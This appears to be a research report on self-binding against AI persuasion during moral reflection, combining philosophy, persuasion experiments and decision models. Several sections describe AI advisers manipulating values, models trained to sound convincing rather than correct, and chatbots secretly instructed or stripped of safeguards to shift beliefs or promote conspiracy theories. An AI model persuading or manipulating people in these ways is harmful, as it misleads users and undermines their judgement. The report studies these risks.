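# Precommitment and self-binding against persuasion in AI-assisted moral reflection

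## Self-binding and AI-assisted moral reflection

Self-binding, or precommitment, means restricting one's future choices because one expects to choose worse later. The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, but he knows he will lose his judgement while he listens. On the advice of the sorceress Circe, he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to hold their course whatever he does. When he hears the song he struggles to get free, but the crew keep rowing until the ship has passed the Sirens.

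The story has four parts that later bindings share: a binder, a bad influence, a restriction and a crew. The binder is the person or group that predicts the bad influence and accepts a limit while still thinking clearly. The restriction, in this case the ropes, lets Ulysses listen but stops him from acting on what he hears. The crew enforces the restriction, and it need not consist of people. During its encryption dispute with the FBI, Apple engineered the iPhone so that the company itself could not read the data on it, and some commentators described the design as a digital Ulysses pact. A human crew, though, has to be out of the influence's reach. Ulysses' sailors have wax in their ears, so they cannot hear the song and be persuaded to untie him.

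In this report, an adviser is any AI system that people consult to work out what they value or ought to do. An adviser may change their minds through skilled persuasion rather than good reasons, and they may be unable to tell at the time which has happened. One response is to set rules beforehand that make some changes of mind slow, hard or impossible to act on.

### The long reflection and its advisers

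The stakes are highest in the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity settles moral questions before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to other stars. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did the most to popularize the idea. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first gets the risk of its own destruction low and keeps it low, then reflects, and then sets about achieving its potential. He guesses that reflecting for centuries or more would be worthwhile, with ordinary life and progress continuing meanwhile, and compares the period to the Renaissance.

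MacAskill's numbers are larger. In interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he imagines ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, and elsewhere suggests a million years. His reason is that people have been confidently wrong about morality before. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. If people today are making mistakes of that size, MacAskill argues, they should give great weight to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

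He thinks it would be reckless during such a period to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, even if one believes in moral facts, as he is inclined to. He would have the systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans keep the judgement or hand it over very gradually. Because the decision then depends on human judgement, an adviser able to sway that judgement can change what is decided.

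*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought, presents the hopeful case for AI-assisted moral reflection before criticising it. Moral reasoning may be too hard for humans to do well. Many moral disputes may rest on factual mistakes or errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out, and AI seems well suited to finding both. Each person might also run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. *The Precipice* described a slow process of reflection, but *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

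In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that people already go to AI for political information and advice on how to act. He expects them to hand over more of their decisions as trust grows, and he thinks many will have no strong views of their own and will be content to be guided one way or another. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the observation that users rely on language models for reasoning in domains with no objective ground truth.

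Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to be fairly unmoved by superintelligent moral advice, which is one reason to think the worry is overblown. They think people will either have no interest in open-ended reflection or not grasp the arguments in the time available, and they compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. This counts somewhat against the hope that everyone will come to agree, but it is less reassuring about persuasion. An argument for a correct but alien view may well fail to move people, whereas an adviser that aims at assent can choose whichever argument works on the person it is advising. Experiments have begun to measure how far present systems actually shift people's values.

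### How an adviser could mislead

AI systems could corrupt human values through hostile or well-meaning influence, even when they work exactly as their owners intend. The computer scientist Wei Dai described both forms as neglected problems of AI safety.

An AI adviser may be hostile. In a world with many AI systems, some of them serving other people or nobody, there is a strong incentive to use one's own systems to shift other people's values to suit oneself. Dai argues that attack is easier than defence because an AI can be trained towards the attacker's goal, which is clear and easy to test by checking whether the person accepted the new value or started acting in the attacker's interest. The defender needs to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a definition of that difference precise enough to train on. Cutting off all outside contact would badly damage one's own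 moral development, since it would have to include contact with other people, who might be passing on what somebody's AI told them. Dai adds that the contest favours people with simple, fixed values, who can tell their AI to block every message that might change them, while people who are unsure of their values still need to learn and so can't do this.

A milder version of the concern does not require a malicious actor. *Sophistry on steroids?*, a philosophical article on persuasive AI, argues that some of the fears are exaggerated and that the central danger is a few powerful actors dominating the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. MacAskill makes the related point that a handful of AI companies, and a few people inside them, currently decide how AI systems behave when a user brings them an ethical dilemma.

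The well-meaning adviser is harder to guard against, since it has no bad intention for anyone to detect. Dai borrows the idea of adversarial examples from machine learning. These are inputs that make a trained system fail badly, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier gets wrong. He suggests that human values may also give sensible answers only in a limited range of familiar situations. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what we most want could in effect be searching for situations where our judgement fails. It could produce, at our request, moral arguments that are extremely convincing but wrong.

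Some readers of Dai's argument found the comparison too strong. One replied that people have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuition, and that explicit reasoning should notice when something is off, since it has carried over to environments very unlike those in which it evolved. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that the confusion when they conflict works as a warning. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and a check good enough against human persuaders may fail against a much stronger search for weak points. He offered cults and Nazism as cases where human persuaders had already got past this check.

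The underlying difficulty is that there is no agreed way to check whether a moral argument is correct. A theory of what future people are worth can't be tested the way a bridge design is tested when traffic crosses it. As a commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objected, long chains of reasoning make this worse because each unchecked step is another chance to go wrong.

In 2026, Michael Dickens extended the point to how developers train these systems. If a developer wants a model that is good at philosophy and asks professional philosophers to grade its arguments, the training rewards arguments that sound right to philosophers, whether or not they are right. Dickens sketched a correction, penalising the model whenever it wins approval for a provably false claim, but doubted that it would work. It also requires questions with provable answers, and developers would have to hope that honesty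 on those carries over to the moral questions that have none.

AI that is far more persuasive than humans but not reliably truthful would leave even the people it never misled worse off. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that once such systems are common, finding an argument convincing is no longer much evidence for its conclusion. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. The argument may be sound, but the listener is no longer justified in relying on it.

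### Deliberation, competition and where persuasion falls

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treats the same problem as part of a larger aim of keeping deliberation separate from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, fighting wars, running campaigns and buying advertisements. He worries that competition selects for whichever people and ideologies are good at winning, and that humanity's values will end up as a by-product.

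Christiano prefers to let competition and reflection continue at the same time but keep them separate. Pausing competition until everyone has finished thinking would mean halting a great deal of economic development as well as war. In his example, Alice and Bob each hand the competing over to an AI system that earns money for them and keeps them safe. Meanwhile, they think at their own pace, and they direct the resources once they know what they want. If the systems are competent and loyal, the competition should not affect the conclusions Alice and Bob reach.

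Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit cleanly on either side of the scheme. Alice needs to talk to Bob to deliberate at all, because he knows things she does not and she should weigh good arguments for his views. But in the same conversation, Bob can filter what he tells her and play on her fears. Talking also gives each of them a motive to become smarter faster than the other, though both would rather go slowly. Christiano does not claim to have a clean answer, but he suggests that they might deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on to avoid some kinds of manipulation. If they separate, they cannot learn from each other, and either may come back as an adversary.

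Christiano and Dai also disagree about how much is at stake. Dai estimated that people will lose a very large share of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, easily more than half. Christiano guessed that they will lose 10 per cent through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent through harder ones. Neither man presents these figures as more than guesses. They differ largely because they disagree about whether people who have been talked into a bad idea eventually recover from it. Christiano mostly expects them to, so he attributes much of the avoidable loss to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions can no longer be changed in practice. This makes self-binding awkward for him, because a rule that protects people from a persuader can also hold them to a mistake, and he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

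### What a binding has to tell apart

A change of values is moral learning if it happens because the new view is better supported, and a persuaded change if the adviser would have produced it whether or not the new view was right.

Suppose Anna and Ben each give up eating chicken after talking to an adviser. Anna's adviser found a story about a childhood pet that moves her every time. It would have found an equally effective story if it had set out to convince her that chickens don't matter. Ben already believes that it is wrong to cause pain for a small benefit, and his adviser shows him the evidence that chickens feel pain and fear. If the evidence had pointed the other way, he would still be eating them. Anna and Ben now hold the same view, so the conclusion can't show which of them learned something. They differ in what they would have concluded if the adviser had argued the other side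 or the evidence had been different.

Someone who doubts that there are moral facts may ask what "right" means in these definitions. One of Dai's critics asked how a person's values can be mistaken if those values are the standard. A modest answer is that a view can count as better supported if the person would still hold it with more facts, more time and other advisers to consult. Anna's view might fail that test even if morality is entirely a human product. Bentham's Bulldog similarly remarks that one can expect careful thought to make a place more beautiful without thinking that beauty is objective.

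Part of the remedy is to change how AI advisers behave. MacAskill would like AI that helps people reflect on their own values without declaring that some moral theory is true, and Dickens wants training that favours correctness over persuasiveness. Self-binding is something people can do themselves, and it has the advantage that they need not first establish that the adviser is trustworthy. However, it is no help against flattery, because an adviser that keeps telling people their present views are excellent does not violate a rule against changing one's mind.

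The available bindings differ mainly in how firmly they hold. A Ulysses contract instructs others to hold a person to an earlier decision even if that person later objects. Psychiatry uses versions of it for patients who, for instance, tend to stop taking their schizophrenia medication when they believe they have recovered. Legislatures and constitutions use entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, often by requiring a supermajority. A high vote threshold gives less protection under correlated persuasion, where one source moves many people in the same direction and their votes are no longer independent. Delayed ratification lets a decision take effect only if those responsible confirm it after a fixed interval. An eternity clause, the firmest of these, is a constitutional provision that no amendment procedure may lawfully change. Each binding needs a guardian,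 the person or body that enforces it and judges whether it applies. Any binding that people can undo also needs a release condition, which sets out what they must show before lifting it.

People who bind themselves against an AI moral adviser's persuasion lack an advantage that Ulysses had. He knew before he sailed that following the Sirens' song meant death, so nothing in it could give him a reason to change course, not even their promise in Homer that whoever listens will sail on knowing more. People consult a moral adviser because they suspect that they are wrong about something and hope to find out what. The formal case for binding depends on present judgement deserving more trust than later judgement, but here the later judgement may be better informed.

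The central difficulty is that a rule to ignore later arguments excludes the good ones along with the bad. Admitting only the good ones would require a way to check whether an argument is correct, which moral argument lacks. If the Athenians of Aristotle's day, wary of clever speakers, had bound themselves never to act on a new argument about slavery, the rule would have protected them from sophists but also shut out the case for abolition.

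## How far AI conversation changes people's values

A rule that keeps out good arguments along with bad ones is worth adopting only if advisers can change people's views a good deal. The clearest evidence that they can comes from politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with the most skilled human persuaders they could recruit. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans and ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all.

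### Contests with expert persuaders

In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them to support the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group.

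Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the proposals, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

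The AI's lead over human debaters seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. This raised their score by only a point, which could be chance. When the researchers then limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

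The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people felt the partner had made things up.

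A limit on how much an adviser may write, and how fast, is a fairly practical binding because it is easy to state and a guardian can enforce it without judging the arguments. But the slowed AI still persuaded as well as coached champions. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, by about 12 points out of 100 on each measure, so the limit may block some learning too.

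These systems seem to persuade more by presenting many facts than in the way Dai fears, by searching for the places where a particular person's judgement fails. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers three earlier experiments in which 76,977 people talked with 19 different models. Simon (2026), summarising the results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, writes that models persuaded better when they included more facts, while tailoring the message to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. Anna's adviser, with its story about a childhood pet, is therefore not typical of present systems, which are more likely to wear users down with a long list of claims that they have no time to check.

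The persuasion also affected how much money people gave. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

### Moral judgements

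A person can change their mind about a policy after learning what it costs without changing their values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change moral judgements themselves. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and aged 23 on average, used a nine-point scale to rate how wrong various acts were. In one scenario, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor performance.

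Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a side at random. It would have argued the opposite case to someone whose first rating was on the other side of 5, so any change it caused came from persuasion.

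The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. It fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency. Ratings of the neutral scenarios stayed at about 5.4 throughout. It is safer to say that the effect lasted than that it grew. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings was well within what chance could produce.

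However, the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and some of this movement would probably have happened without any persuasion. Someone who rates an act 3 today may rate it 4 tomorrow because they read the scenario differently or are in another mood. Unusually low ratings therefore tend to rise when researchers ask again, and unusually high ones tend to fall (regression to the mean).

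The steady average in the neutral condition does not rule out regression to the mean, because the average would still be 5.4 if low first ratings rose and high ones fell by similar amounts. A fair test would compare persuaded and neutral scenarios that started from the same rating. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses in their supplement rule out regression to the mean, but their results section gives no figures for these analyses.

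The published averages allow a crude check of how much drift could explain. Suppose that ratings drift towards the neutral average of 5.4. Immediately after the conversations, the low ratings had risen by about 57 per cent of the distance to that point, and the high ratings had fallen by about 19 per cent. Drift alone should move both groups by about the same proportion. So even if it explained the whole shift towards leniency, it would explain only about a third of the shift towards strictness. People and scenarios differ in where their ratings settle, but the check suggests that the chatbot did make people stricter. That result comes from just 26 participants, and the evidence that the chatbot made anyone more lenient is weaker.

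It is also unclear whether the participants noticed what the chatbot was doing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they rated the two chatbots as equally likable and equally convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is pressing a view on them and still find it no more convincing than a pleasant one that isn't.

It is also unclear how deep the changes went. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants rated the act as less wrong but did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought it deserved. Teng and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told the chatbot to try to change only the wrongness rating. Alternatively, participants may have changed their ratings more than their view of the act.

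### False beliefs and their correction

The evidence that an AI can persuade people in either direction is stronger for matters of fact. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

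The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o, which kept its safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions. A fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so the AI could lead people roughly as far away from the truth as towards it. Participants also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

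Arguments for the truth produced the largest changes of mind more often than arguments against it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

Costello and colleagues then told the misled participants what had happened and gave them a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This supports Christiano's expectation that people talked into a bad idea mostly recover from it.

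But moral arguments can rarely be corrected under such good conditions. The second AI responded within minutes and could identify the false claims. If an argument about the worth of future people goes wrong, it may be because it gives one consideration too much or too little weight against another, and then there is no list of false claims to rebut. Belief ended up below its starting point, which could also mean that some participants agreed with whichever AI had spoken to them last.

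When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 23 to 6 per cent. That case then raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier rise, while the model's case against the theories reduced belief about as much as before.

Such an instruction would probably have less effect in moral conversations. Even in this experiment, the AI used mostly accurate claims to move people slightly towards theories that were nearly all false. An adviser on moral questions has less need for false claims. The story that turned Anna against eating chicken, for example, may have been entirely true.

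### Who starts the conversation

Researchers arranged all of these conversations, and people outside experiments rarely talk to an AI that has been instructed to change their minds. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

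The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On a question with two answers, these shifts correspond to 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

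Simon also argues against alarm. He accepts that AI can persuade, but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them afterwards. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, a modest saving on the $100 for traditional methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that if AI could out-persuade everyone in practice, its effects should be showing up by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. He finds no evidence that they are.

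These arguments are convincing about elections but much less so about moral reflection. A person who asks an adviser what they owe to animals has already given the question their attention. They stay with the topic and want to hear new arguments, so 0.36 is the better guide for them. The figure of 0.034 fits someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets and occasionally mentions politics. It may be so small partly because the policy seldom came up.

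Even 0.36 could be too high for people who choose to reflect. They can stop whenever they like, ask a second adviser or talk to a friend, and they may be more careful than survey participants. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary chatbot use, so its effect may have had less time to fade than the effects of the earliest covert arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months.

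The estimate could also be too low, because it comes from one conversation and a person may return to an adviser hundreds of times. Nobody has measured whether the effects of many open conversations add up. Kalla's covert arguments had very little effect over eight weeks, which is some reason to doubt that they do, but those users had not come for advice on the subject.

No experiment has yet measured the kind of superhuman persuader that Dai worries about. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems beat the best humans available only by writing more. An adviser that was also much better than people at choosing arguments could have a far larger effect, and there is no good way to estimate that effect from these results.

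No one has followed deep values over years. Teng and colleagues measured ratings of single acts for two weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues followed opinions on British policy for less than a year. A person's religion or their sense of what they owe to strangers may be much harder to shift than these ratings and opinions. Such values could also change through many small steps that a study of one conversation would miss.

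### Whether warnings are enough

Knowing that an AI is biased may not protect people from being persuaded by it, which would give them more reason to bind themselves in advance. Researchers from Cornell and other universities had 2,500 people consult an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. They gave the AI a left-wing slant on some issues and a right-wing slant on others. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a news report on the study, reports that the writers' own views moved towards the AI's position in both cases, and that warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

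Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy with a label attributing them to an AI, a label attributing them to a human expert, or no label. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups, even though more than 90 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

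Other experiments have had more success in reducing AI's persuasiveness. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), based on a British experiment from July 2026, reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching about AI gives some protection. In an American experiment with 2,144 people, the strongest of several messages about possible bias in ChatGPT reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

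The content of the warnings may explain part of the difference. A label identifies who wrote an argument, which is no reason to think the argument is bad. With a disclosure of intent, people know that the other side wants them to agree, so they have a reason to ask what it has left out. It is harder to explain why the warnings in the writing study failed, since they were specific about the bias. Perhaps people who write with an AI's help come to treat its points as their own.

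Even the message that cut persuasion by 28 per cent left most of the effect in place. Disclosure also does not help with Dai's well-meaning adviser, because that adviser would have nothing to disclose.

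## When it is rational to bind a later self

Warnings leave most of an adviser's influence in place, so people may prefer to restrict in advance how they can act on a change of mind. Economists and philosophers have worked out when this is rational, mostly for weaknesses such as overspending and smoking.

### Plans that people will not keep

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to consume a fixed stock of something over a period and picks the plan that looks best today. He concluded that the person generally won't keep to the plan if they are free to reconsider it later, even if everything else turns out as they expected.

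The reason is that people give less weight to pleasures that are further away. At time τ, Strotz's consumer tries to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings and λ is the weight. The weight depends on how far off the date is, so it changes as the date comes closer.

Suppose someone gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. They can have a treat worth 100 in one year or a treat worth 150 in two years. Today the treats count for 50 and 75, so they plan to wait for the larger one. A year later the smaller treat is immediate and counts for 100, while the larger still counts for 75. They take the smaller one, even though they have learned nothing new about either treat.

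Strotz showed that people keep to their plans only if the weight they give a future reward falls at a constant rate with delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ with k fixed. If each year of delay reduces that weight by a fifth, the two treats are worth 80 and 96 today and 100 and 120 a year later, so the larger one stays ahead.

People who don't notice this conflict typically become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who notice it can precommit, either by making the choice irrevocable or by arranging a penalty for their later self, or they can accept that they will change their minds and choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Someone who expects an adviser to talk them into anything might follow the second strategy by not starting the conversation.

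### Which self to side with

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) asks what other people should do when someone wants help against their own later wishes. He starts from a scene in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to close the wound. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them to stop. They ignore him, and afterwards he shows no regret or resentment.

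Schelling says that people in such situations behave as if two selves took turns in command. He distinguishes this from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who knows he will want to watch a film tonight may ask for a hotel room with a television so that he can watch it. Another traveller who knows he will want the same thing may pay extra for a room without a television, to stop himself from watching.

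A helper usually sides with the self who asked for help. If a man asks his friends to keep him from driving when he is drunk, they will have to explain themselves to him the next day, when he is sober. Schelling lists many other states in which people discount what someone says they want, including drowsiness, terror, infatuation and religious fervour. Religious fervour comes close to a change of values, but he means temporary moods.

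He also admits that he described these cases in language meant to make them look easy. He writes only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed has no say in the argument. The self that wants discipline is not always the one to support. People usually sympathise with someone trying to eat less, but much less when that person is a girl with anorexia.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made self-binding part of a theory of rationality. Rothwell's philosophy dissertation, *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), describes Elster's aim as showing that people can need self-binding and still be rational. They can foresee their own weakness of will even when they can't overcome it directly, so they deal with it indirectly. One of Elster's examples is a smoker who tells her friends she is quitting so that they will mock her if she starts again.

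### The Russian nobleman

In all these cases the bad influence passes. Ahab's pain stops, the drunk sobers up and the smoker's craving fades. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which the change lasts.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

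Parfit thinks most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him, except when something clouds his judgement. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, begging for one later does not release the friend, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. Parfit treats Odysseus at the mast the same way. But the Russian's judgement may be unclouded. He may have thought calmly and simply no longer want to give the land away.

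The wife may still feel bound, which Parfit explains by arguing that a person's survival over time consists mainly in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. After a large enough change, it may be more accurate to speak of a later self than of the same person. The wife can then think that she made her promise to the young man she married, that he no longer exists, and that the man in front of her cannot release her on his behalf. Parfit compares this to a promise to help the children of someone who has since died.

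The same view weakens the young man's right to ask for the promise. Parfit notes that if people have successive selves, someone who makes a promise can plausibly bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is in effect somebody else, the young man is giving away land that will belong to another person.

A lasting change also removes the usual evidence that a binding was right. Once Ahab recovers, he can say whether he is glad that the sailors held him, and his answer is evidence because he is no longer in pain. If the Russian's wife keeps her promise, the husband who asked for it never returns to thank her, and the man he has become may resent her for the rest of his life. If she breaks it, he will be grateful whether he has learned something or has just grown used to the idea of being rich. People whom an adviser has talked into new values may be grateful in the same way, much as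 Costello and colleagues' participants gave better ratings to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories.

Parfit retold the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a version quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016). There the young man asks his wife to regard the older man as "his corrupted later self", where the 1973 version has only "his later self". The wife would need to know whether the change is corruption. Perhaps her husband has found that peasants on a neighbouring estate lost their land to moneylenders within a year of receiving it. Her promise would then stop him from acting on something he had learned.

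The young man has one good reason to bind himself, and it does not depend on anyone's later approval. He can identify in advance a cause that would change his mind whether or not socialism is right. Owning vast estates makes most people less willing to give them away, so a change of mind around the time he inherits is weak evidence against his ideals. People who consult an AI adviser can sometimes make a similar prediction, for instance if they know that the company behind it profits from one answer, but often they will have no such information.

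### A rule for deciding

Someone who can't rely on later approval has to decide beforehand, by guessing what kinds of change are coming. Let q be the chance that a proposed change of values is moral learning, so that 1 − q is the chance that it is a persuaded change. Let G be the gain from adopting a learned change and L the loss from adopting a persuaded one. The binding stops a share bL of the learned changes and a share bP of the persuaded ones, and it costs C to set up and live with. Binding pays when

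(1 − q) · bP · L > q · bL · G + C

The left side is the harm that the binding prevents. The right side is the value of the learning it blocks, plus its cost.

Binding can be worthwhile even when most changes of mind are for the better. In an invented example, seven changes in ten come from learning (q = 0.7) and the rest from persuasion. A persuaded change does four times as much harm as a learned one does good (L = 40, G = 10). The binding stops 60 per cent of persuaded changes and 30 per cent of learned ones (bP = 0.6, bL = 0.3), and it imposes a burden of 1. It then prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 × 40 = 7.2, and its own expected harm, from blocked learning and the burden together, is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 3.1.

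If the binding stops only 20 per cent of persuaded changes, it prevents a loss of 2.4 but causes a loss of 3.1, so the person is better off without it. With the other numbers unchanged, it has to stop about 26 per cent of persuaded changes to be worthwhile. A binding could stop learning more than it stops persuasion. For example, a skilled adviser might easily meet a rule that every new moral view needs a detailed written defence, while a friend who is right but inarticulate never could.

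The size of L matters just as much. Being talked into a bad idea does less harm if people usually recover from it, as Christiano expects. If L is 10 instead of 40, even the better binding prevents a loss of only 1.8 and is not worth having. The case for binding is therefore strongest when a person might do something irreversible before recovering.

The rule compares consulting an adviser under a binding with consulting one freely, but it leaves out the option of not consulting one at all. In the first example, a person without the binding expects to gain 7 from learning and lose 12 to persuasion. The binding reduces these to 4.9 and 4.8 but imposes a further loss of 1, so the person is still slightly worse off than if they had stayed away. The binding would have to stop a little over two-thirds of persuaded changes before consulting became worthwhile. Staying away may not be possible, though,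 if friends and colleagues all pass on what their own advisers told them.

The rule's quantities are hard to estimate. The closest thing to a measurement of bP and bL comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that instructing an AI to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them. An equally selective binding on moral persuasion would be very attractive, but an accuracy rule is unlikely to provide one.

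Nobody can measure q for moral questions, and the person estimating it is the one whose values are in doubt. Someone certain of their present views would set q at zero and refuse every argument against them. Philosophers discuss this reasoning as the dogmatism paradox. G is also easy to underestimate. A slave-owner in Aristotle's Athens would have seen little to gain from a better view of slavery, because he did not know what was wrong with his own.

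### Freedom inside a limit

The decision rule takes the binding as given, but people can also choose its form. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out the best form for someone who expects both temptation and useful new information. Removing all later choice would be best if the person expected only temptation, while keeping every option open would be best if they expected only new information.

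In the model, a person divides their money between spending now (c) and saving for later (k). Just before choosing, they learn how much they need the money now, perhaps because they have fallen ill. A number θ, which averages 1, measures this need. At the same moment, they are tempted to undervalue the future by a factor β between 0 and 1. U(c) and W(k) measure the satisfaction from spending and saving. The earlier self wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), but the later self, who makes the choice, maximises θU(c) + βW(k).

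Only the later self knows how much it needs to spend, and it always wants to spend too much. If an outsider could verify the need, the earlier self could sign a contract that allowed extra spending only for real illness, and temptation would do no harm. People who bind themselves against persuasion face a similar problem, since they have no outsider who can verify that a moral argument is good.

Amador and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how needs vary, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, which lets the person spend as they like up to a limit.

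A tempted person with need θ spends like an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and β is 0.5. Someone with a need of 0.8 will spend as if it were 1.6. That is too much, but people do sometimes have a need of 1.6, and the earlier self would want to allow for it. Someone with a need of 1.2 will spend as if it were 2.4, but nobody has a need that great, so the earlier self can forbid that much spending and lose nothing of value.

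The best limit is stricter than this. It allows the spending that suits the average need of the people it restrains. In the example, that average is about 1.33, and the limit restrains people in two-thirds of cases. If temptation is weaker, with β at 0.8, the limit rises to suit a need of about 1.67 and restrains people in only a third of cases.

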